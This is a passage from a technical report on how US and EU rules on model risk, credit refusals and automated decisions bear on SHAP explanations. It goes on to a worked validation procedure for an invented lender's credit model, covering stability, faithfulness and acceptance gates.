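| GDPR, Article 15: a company explains an automated decision to the person affected | In force | Unfaithful |

### Model risk guidance for US banks

SR 11-7, the guidance that the April fraud study cited when it called some explanations suitable for documentation, no longer applies. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011. The OCC published it as Bulletin 2011-12. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds Bulletin 2011-12, a handbook booklet for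 examiners and a 1997 guide to credit scoring models. The booklet was more explicit about explanations. It directed examiners to check whether a bank's model ratings took explainability into account, according to *Managing explanations* by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025).

The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine learning, including the model types discussed so far, but not generative or agentic AI. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

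The agencies mention explanations once, in the part on validation. Validators have to judge whether a model's design is sound, and where a theoretical evaluation is impractical, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". They do not define these measures or say how good they must be. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and use "explainability" for methods such as SHAP, but most researchers use the two words loosely, so SHAP probably qualifies. Uddin and Aziz chose the cut-off of 0.7 for Kendall's W in the April fraud study themselves.

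For a validator, an unfaithful explanation is the more serious problem. The agencies want independent experts to challenge a model critically, and an expert who sees "time at address" in the refused applicant's explanation might reject the model over a questionable feature that it does not use. The expert could also approve a model because the explanation omits a questionable feature that the model does use.

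Unstable explanations matter more once the model is in use. The guidance recommends ongoing monitoring, and a bank that compares feature rankings from year to year needs to know whether a change in the rankings comes from the model or the explainer.

The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, which does not work for SHAP values. A default can show that a prediction was too low, but no later event shows how much of the prediction should be attributed to utilisation. There is also a case for treating the explainer itself as a model. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates, which arguably describes Kernel SHAP. They do not address whether explainers count as models, but a bank that validates its credit model and not the software that generates the refusal reasons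 has left part of the decision process unvalidated.

The agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive a vendor's code or data, but they still expect the bank to understand the product. If the vendor supplies only scores, the bank cannot run TreeSHAP and has to use a method such as Kernel SHAP.

More rules may follow. The OCC announced in April that the agencies would soon request information on banks' use of AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

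### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in US lending and gives refused applicants a right to reasons. Regulation B sets out the details in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes. The lender must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and stating that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

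The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which amounts to requiring faithfulness. Conditional SHAP values and DASH averages may not meet this requirement, because either can name a factor that the lender's own model uses little or not at all. Lin and Wang's advice to keep unstable mid-ranked columns out of refusal letters also conflicts with the commentary, which forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason.

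The commentary does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but it describes two acceptable ones. Both were designed for scorecards, which give points for each factor and add them up. In both, the lender reports the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of a comparison group. One method uses the applicants who just reached the passing score as that group, and the other uses all applicants.

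For a scorecard, this is the same calculation as marginal SHAP. If $p_k(x_k)$ is the number of points for factor $k$ and $G$ is the comparison group, the shortfall is

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{b \in G} p_k(b_k) - p_k(x_k) = -\phi_k$$

where $\phi_k$ is the SHAP value with $G$ as the background data. A tree ensemble with interactions has no separate score for each factor, so the commentary's calculation cannot be applied directly. It also accepts any method with "substantially similar" results, but gives no way to judge similarity in such a model. SHAP is a natural extension of the scorecard method, though the commentary doesn't endorse it.

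The two comparison groups can produce different letters. Person B, with a score of −2, narrowly passed. Measured against people like B, the refused applicant gets 2 for history, 1 for missed payments and 0 for utilisation. Suppose 45% of all applicants resemble A, 45% resemble B and 10% resemble the refused applicant. Measured against all of them, the refused applicant gets 1.8 for utilisation, 1.35 for history and 0.9 for missed payments. Utilisation is missing from the first letter but is the main reason in the second, although the commentary accepts both groups. A lender should therefore choose one group, record the choice and use it for every applicant.

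Under this rule, instability is a problem mainly when it changes which factors the lender names. The commentary does not require the lender to rank the reasons, or to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so two runs that name the same factors in a different order produce equivalent letters. If the set of factors changes, as the top three often did in Hwang and colleagues' tests, a lender that stops at three reasons would send different letters. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so a lender cannot avoid the problem by listing every factor.

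A lender may tell rejected applicants that they can request the reasons within 60 days, instead of giving the reasons with the refusal. It has 30 days to answer a request, and by then it may have retrained the model or changed the background data. The reasons must still describe the model that made the decision, so the lender has to save the explanation when it refuses the application or keep everything needed to recompute it.

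Even an accurate SHAP explanation of a credit score gives the wrong reasons for a refusal if another part of the process caused it. If a fixed rule refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the refusal letter must name the bankruptcy, whatever the score's SHAP values are. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment.

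The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of sample forms. The bureau withdrew both interpretations on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the regulation and commentary remain, and they make no exception for complex models.

The bureau also amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the main changes remove the test for unintentional discrimination, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special-purpose credit programmes. None of them concerns the duty to give reasons.

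### The EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system and a deployer uses it. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, explains that the provider's instructions for use should contain the information a deployer needs to construct an explanation.

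Article 86 covers the explanation a deployer must give the person affected. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. They have this right if a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. But the annex's credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the models in Uddin's study would probably not be covered.

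Neither article names an explanation method. For the refused applicant, the "main elements" would have to include the score and the factors behind it, and an unfaithful explanation would get those factors wrong. SHAP values alone would also leave out the system's role, such as whether the score decided the case or an employee could overrule it. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right to an explanation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge a decision. That is difficult if the reasons are wrong or change between the first letter and the appeal.

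Instability is a bigger concern under Article 13 because two companies have to produce compatible explanations. A provider may use its own background data to compute the SHAP values in a credit model's documentation, while a lender explains refusals using a sample of local customers. The lender's refusal letters may then contradict the documentation, even though both sets of SHAP values are correct. To prevent this, the provider's instructions would need to specify the explainer, its settings and the background data.

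The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Article 13. These sections now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Article 86 keeps its original date of 2 August 2026 because the amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, where the European Commission's *Article 86* page still lists it.

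It is doubtful that Article 86 helps refused applicants yet, because the right applies only to high-risk systems and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among the postponed sections. The amended Act also covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Read literally, the clause would exempt a private lender's existing credit model until a significant redesign after December 2027. It does not specify whether retraining counts as a design change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that bank guidance is similarly unclear about what counts as a change to an AI model.

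### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people subject to automated decisions the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

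The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step in the algorithm would not be enough. But the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

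"Actually applied" again requires a faithful explanation, but SHAP values do not provide what the suggestion about different data requires. The refused applicant needs a score of −2 or lower for approval. Reducing credit utilisation below 50% would bring the score to −4. Removing the missed payment would bring it only to 0, and a long credit history only to −1, so neither change would be enough alone. Yet with person B as the background, which matches the US commentary's group of narrowly approved applicants, credit utilisation has a SHAP value of 0, so the explanation would omit the only single change that reverses the refusal.

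To answer the Court's question, the lender has to change the data and rerun the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues propose. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest giving ordinary consumers this kind of answer, for example that a mortgage would have been approved if the average debt had been 15% lower.

### What supervisors write about SHAP

*Managing explanations* comes from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, though it represents only the views of its four authors. Citing a 2024 survey by UK regulators, it reports that feature importance and SHAP are the most widely used explanation methods among the financial firms surveyed. It lists five limitations of such methods:

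| Limitation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation may not reflect the model's actual decision |
| Instability | Small changes in the input can produce very different explanations |
| Failure to generalise | An explanation may not hold for a wider population |
| No ground truth | No universally accepted metric shows whether an explanation is correct |
| Misleading interpretations | A wrong explanation can look plausible |

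Instability here means only sensitivity to the input. The list omits changes caused by reruns, new background data and retraining, which are the most likely to affect a refusal letter. Supervisors have set no thresholds, probably because there is no accepted metric. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that a model's explainability is rarely a yes-or-no matter, and that the acceptable level depends on the context and on who is asking.

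Research has also shown that explanations can be made to mislead an auditor, so the audited company should not control every setting.

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary, a paper from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) suggests that supervisors could allow complex AI systems only if insurers also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limitations. If the risk is high or the tools are inadequate, insurers could consider simpler models instead. Auditors and supervisors should also get more technical detail than policyholders.

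In one IAIS example of what a customer might see, a SHAP explanation attributes 40% of the influence on an insurance premium to driving history, 30% to the type of vehicle and 20% to location. Such percentages are easy to read, but they don't show the background data they depend on. For the refused applicant, utilisation accounts for 44% of the total with A and B as background, 67% with only A and 0% with only B.

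Percentages also fail when some features raise the score and others lower it. In an earlier example, an applicant with light credit use, three missed payments and a short history had SHAP values of −2.0 for utilisation, 3.0 for missed payments and 0.5 for history. As shares of the 1.5 total, these are −133%, 200% and 33%. A customer would understand the result better if the insurer or lender named the comparison group and listed the factors that raised the score separately from those that lowered it.

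## How to validate explanations before relying on them

No regulator sets a passing standard for SHAP explanations, so a company has to decide which checks to run and what counts as passing. The example here is an invented lender whose boosted-tree credit model has 20 columns. The lender refuses applicants whose logit is above −2 and gives three reasons in each refusal letter.

### Record the set-up

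The lender starts by writing down everything that could change the explanation:

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Use | Three reasons in a refusal letter |
| Unit explained | The 20 columns of one application |
| Output | Logit |
| Explainer | Interventional TreeSHAP, with the software version |
| Background data | 200 random applicants who narrowly passed, with an average logit of −2.4 |
| Seeds | One for training, another for choosing the background rows |

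Which failures matter depends on how the explanation will be used. A refusal letter has to describe the model that made the decision, while a description of "what drives our refusals" in an annual report also has to hold after the model is retrained. Using separate random seeds for training the model and drawing the SHAP background sample lets the lender change one at a time.

The validation record should name the explainer, because a stability result for one explainer may not hold for another. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* compares three chest X-ray classifiers, all with an AUC above 0.99. InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations under one heat-map method and DenseNet201 under another. The paper recommends that companies name the method in regulatory submissions.

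The lender also checks that the saved model reproduces the scores behind its past decisions. Uddin did this for every model in the fraud study *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* before explaining any of them.

### Set the pass levels

The next step is to set the pass levels, before seeing any results, because someone who has seen the results can usually find a measure that passes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, fixed its levels in advance and reported several failures against them. One test checked whether 90% intervals for the effect of a word contained the exact value when the model's probabilities were rounded to two decimals. The pass level was 85%, but Kernel SHAP's intervals contained the exact value only 59% to 63% of the time. A lender that buys rounded scores from a vendor has the same problem, since default risks of 3.1% and 3.4% both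 round to 0.03.

The levels should apply to the part of the explanation that someone will read. The invented lender's letters give three reasons in no particular order, so the lender tests whether two explanations include the same three. It requires this in 90% of comparisons because its staff can review about one refusal in ten by hand. Another lender might reasonably choose a different level.

| Check | Pass level | Result |
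|---|---|---|
| Formula with a known answer | Exact match | Match |
| Sum of contributions | Gap below 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| New background rows | Same three reasons in 90% of pairs | 86%, then 94% with 1,000 rows |
| Retraining, all 20 columns | Kendall's W of 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Retraining, reasons in the letter | Same three reasons in 90% of pairs | 58% |
| Small input noise | Same three reasons in 90% of cases | 93% |
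| Removal test, refused applicants | Three times the effect of random columns | 0.54 against 0.16 |

### Check the calculation

The quickest way to find programming errors is to run the explainer on a model whose correct SHAP values are known. The three-feature credit model from the first section can serve as this test. With persons A and B as background, any correct marginal explainer must return 2.0 for utilisation, 1.5 for history and 1.0 for missed payments. The test model needs an interaction, as this one has, because an additive model cannot reveal errors from sampling too few coalitions.

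The lender then tests the whole pipeline. It keeps its real application data, invents a default formula, generates outcomes from it, trains its usual model on them and compares the resulting reasons with the formula's exact SHAP values. Suppose the explainer is right about the formula, but the three reasons for the trained model's predictions match the formula's for only 84% of applicants. The explanations may still describe the trained model correctly. The other 16% are applicants for whom the model learned something different from the formula.

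Synthetic data used to test an explanation method should have the same correlations as the real data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best on every kind of data in its benchmark, so passing a test on independent columns is weak evidence that a method will work for a lender whose columns are correlated.

The sum check applies to every real case. One refused applicant has a logit of 1.0 and the baseline is −2.4, so the contributions must add up to 1.0 − (−2.4) = 3.4. The lender can set a strict limit on the error because TreeSHAP is exact. In Uddin's study, its contributions matched XGBoost's output to within 0.000002. Explainers that sample, such as Expected Gradients, need a looser limit. Kernel SHAP always passes because its regression forces the contributions to add up to the right total.

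### Change one thing at a time

TreeSHAP gives the same answer every time for the same background, so the lender draws new background rows for each rerun. It explains 500 refused applicants using five different samples of 200 rows, giving ten pairs of explanations per applicant. The three reasons agree in 86% of pairs, which is too few. With 1,000 rows, the sampling noise falls by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five), and agreement rises to 94%. Using more rows is a fair fix because the comparison group is still everyone who narrowly passed. The lender then stores the 1,000 rows so that it can reproduce any letter.

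For the retraining test, the lender trains five models on the same data with different seeds and keeps the background rows and applicants fixed. Retraining takes little time; in Uddin's study, training an XGBoost model took between 2 and 9.5 seconds. The table gives one applicant's SHAP values under three of the five models. Model 1 is the one in use.

| Column | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
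| Utilisation | **0.90** | **0.85** | 0.48 |
| Last month's bill | **0.70** | 0.40 | **0.65** |
| Bill of the month before | 0.40 | **0.75** | **0.55** |
| Missed payments | **0.50** | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Recent inquiries | 0.35 | **0.45** | 0.30 |
| Short history | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.50** |

The three largest values in each column are in bold. Any two models share only one of their three reasons, a top-three overlap of 0.2. Yet if the other 14 features keep places 7 to 20 in the same order, Kendall's W for the three models' rankings is 0.99. The lender's global ranking also has a W of 0.99, but the reasons in the letters agree in only 58% of pairs.

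*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes a test for each pair of features. The analyst trains at least five models, divides the average gap between the two importances by its standard error, and calls the order unstable if the result is below 1.96. Passing the test shows which feature is more important on average, but not that the next model will agree. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a pair that just passes with five models still reverses in about 19% of single models. With 25 models, a pair can pass and still reverse in about 35% of them, because the standard error shrinks as models are added while the variation between single models stays the same. For letters, the lender should count how often the order reverses across models.

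The last of the three stability tests adds noise to the inputs. The lender varies each amount by no more than real records vary, for example through rounding, and recalculates utilisation whenever it changes a balance. If the reasons change, the lender checks whether the score also jumped, since a threshold near that applicant may explain both.

The three results need separate reporting because only the retraining check failed. Their 82% average makes this look like a mild general weakness. More background rows would not fix that failure.

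### Run the removal test

Stability checks do not test faithfulness, so the lender also measures normalised comprehensiveness, the share of the gap between an applicant's score and the baseline that disappears when selected columns are replaced. It compares the result for each applicant's three reasons with the result for three random columns. In an additive model with 20 columns, replacing three at random removes 15% of the gap on average, so a result of 16% for the three reasons would be little better than chance.

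The three reasons remove 54% for refused applicants. For approved applicants they remove 38%, compared with 15% for random columns. The lender keeps the two groups separate because it sends letters only to refused applicants.

Beating the average random list is a weak test, because single random lists vary a lot. Balfaqih and Arief compared SHAP with 20 random orders for each of 120 combinations of model and seed, and SHAP beat every one. They also found that replacing SHAP's top five features flipped 22.5% of predictions, compared with 5.2% for random features. The invented lender can likewise count how many refusals turn into approvals.

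Error bars should account for one person appearing several times in the data. Uddin resampled whole cards instead of single payments, because payments on one card are not independent. A lender with repeat applicants should likewise resample people instead of applications.

### Responses to a failed check

After the retraining failure, the lender's letter still accurately describes model 1, which made the decision, but the lender cannot promise that the same reasons will hold after the next rebuild.

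Grouping correlated columns is the easiest remedy. Adding the two bills' SHAP values gives 1.10, 1.15 and 1.20 in the three models, so "recent bills" comes first every time, and utilisation is always among the top three. The other top-three feature varies between missed payments, inquiries and history. Across all refused applicants, grouping raises agreement from 58% to 79%, which still isn't enough to pass.

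The lender might notice that a letter with four grouped reasons would include missed payments under all three models. Switching to that format could be sensible, but the idea came from looking at the results, so the lender needs to test it on applicants it has not yet examined.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over models only as an offline check, but the lender could also use the average to score each applicant, by taking the mean logit of 25 models. If the lender combined only the three models in the table, the SHAP values would be 1.15 for bills, 0.74 for utilisation and 0.43 for missed payments. Rebuilding all 25 models would still shift the averages, but by about a fifth as much as rebuilding one model. The lender would, however, have a larger model to run and validate.

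The ranges are more useful in the model's file than in the letter to the applicant, who needs the reasons the lender's model used. They are 0.38 to 0.50 for missed payments, 0.30 to 0.45 for inquiries and 0.30 to 0.50 for history, and a validator can see from the overlap that the third reason is unsettled.

A lender must give reasons when it refuses someone, so if the SHAP explanation is unreliable, it can send the application to an employee and put that employee's reasons in the letter. Fraud teams have more freedom and can show an alert without a list of columns. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) suggests withholding SHAP explanations when the model has too little training data near a case, and telling the reader so. Its example is a glass sample that lies far from the training samples on the two columns SHAP ranks highest. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*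 (2025) applies the idea to explanation quality, with a method that learns to reject poor explanations from any explainer, though someone must first define "poor".

### Models that are readable by design

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be a copy of it, so any simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere. This objection applies most strongly to methods such as LIME, which imitate the model. SHAP values are exact answers to a specific question, but people often want the answer to a different one, as the two utilisation models showed.

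The usual reply is that readable models predict less well. Three comparisons with logistic regression suggest that the cost varies a great deal:

| Data | Measure | Logistic regression | Tree model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 public datasets (Thackshanaramana) | Accuracy | 0.792 | 0.827 |
| Freight (Balfaqih and Arief) | Accuracy | 0.843 | 0.868 |
| Card fraud, April version (Uddin and Aziz) | Average precision | 0.168 | 0.469 |

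On the freight data, logistic regression makes 25 more mistakes per thousand shipments. In the thyroid study, it predicted about as well as the tree models. On card fraud it did far worse, although that figure comes from the random split that Uddin later replaced. Logistic regression is also the simplest readable model. More flexible ones, such as explainable boosting machines, learn a separate curve for each column. Uddin and Aziz mention them as an option but don't test them. The table may therefore overstate how much predictive performance a readable model loses.

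A readable model removes the explainer's noise, but its explanations can still change when it is retrained. The two models of customers' bills in the impossibility proof were both readable, yet they ranked the bills in opposite orders. For a lender with 20 columns, training a readable model takes little effort, and if its losses are close to those of the boosted trees, there is little reason to prefer the trees.

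### Proposed acceptance gates

Several recent papers propose a score for deciding whether an explanation may be used. The April fraud study proposed a cut-off of 0.7 for Kendall's W, but Uddin's revision removed it, along with the discussion of regulatory compliance.

Thackshanaramana's threshold of 0.7 for the average correlation between several models' explanations would flag about three in four explanations, because only the top quarter of the cases studied scored above 0.7. The paper suggests sending the lowest-scoring cases to human review. The score also depends on which models are compared. Four of the ten pairs compare a tree model with logistic regression, and these pairs agree least, so leaving out logistic regression would raise most scores even though the remaining models' explanations would not change.

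In *Reliability-Oriented Evaluation of Explanation Signals under Real and Synthetic Stress Tests*, Alshanti combines three thresholds into a gate. To pass, a model's feature ranking must be stable across training runs, change little when the test data are disturbed, and share enough top features with a different type of model. On wine data, Alshanti counted 18 of 40 runs as audit errors. The gate kept seven runs, none of them errors. On another split, 14 of 40 runs were errors, but only one of the 15 runs the gate kept was. Random selection would match this less than 1% of the time, so the gate picks out better runs.

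It also rejects most of them, and with only seven runs left, the 95% interval for the error rate reaches 35%. The test used each model's own global importances instead of SHAP values, so it does not cover single decisions. Two of the reported top-five overlaps, 0.167 and 0.571, are impossible, because two lists of five can only overlap by 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 or 1.

*Trust Triangle* (2026) scores each column in a fraud detector that flags transactions it cannot reconstruct well. Agreement between SHAP and two other methods on that column makes up 40% of the score, and their overall agreement makes up 20%. The other 40% measures whether the model's reconstruction errors for the column differ between frauds and normal payments, which penalises accurate explanations of a bad model. For example, if overall agreement is 0.5, a column on which the three methods agree perfectly but whose errors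 are unrelated to fraud scores 0.50. A column on which they almost completely disagree (0.1) scores 0.54 if its errors differ strongly between frauds and normal payments. A validator needs to know if the model relies on the first column, but the score ranks that column lower.

Even exact SHAP values can fail a validation check. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a reliability index based on several axioms and proves that exact Shapley values violate the axiom about redundant features. A low score on that axiom may therefore come from the definition of SHAP rather than an error in the calculation.

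These checks are more useful for choosing cases to investigate than for certifying explanations. None of them tests whether a refused applicant would get the same three reasons.

### What the toolkits cover

Toolkits can save some of the programming. According to Thackshanaramana, OpenXAI and the framework by Hedström and colleagues, who built Quantus, score explanations for properties such as faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Both hold the model fixed and vary the explanation method, so they are a natural source for the removal and noise tests, but the lender has to write the retraining test itself. It also has to write the comparison of the three reasons, since only the lender knows how its letters group the columns.

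### What the checks cannot show

Every check in the procedure compares the explanation with the model, so none shows whether the model is right about people. If high utilisation raises the score, the removal test can confirm that the model responds to it, but paying off a card may not make the applicant any more likely to repay. Finding out would take an experiment or a causal study of borrowers. A pass also covers only the cases tested. Even with agreement in 94% of pairs, some applicants' reasons still depend on the background rows, and the lender must rerun the explanations to find out which applicants are affected.

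The checks also don't show that an explanation helps its reader. In the review by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, showing participants conditional SHAP values raised their odds of reporting higher confidence (odds ratio 1.58 compared with no explanation), but left their odds of a correct decision almost unchanged (0.99). The researchers recommend using scores such as sparsity and deletion AUC only for debugging. A company that wants to know whether explanations help its analysts should give some analysts cases without explanations, and measure accuracy and confidence separately.

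People can also misread a correct explanation. For one freight shipment, Balfaqih and Arief found that most models' SHAP values for quantity were positive while LIME's coefficients were negative. SHAP compared the shipment's quantity with that of other shipments, while LIME estimated the effect of a slightly larger quantity. A refused applicant could likewise mistake a reason in the letter for advice on what to change. The lender can check for this by showing sample letters to a few people and asking what they would change before applying again.
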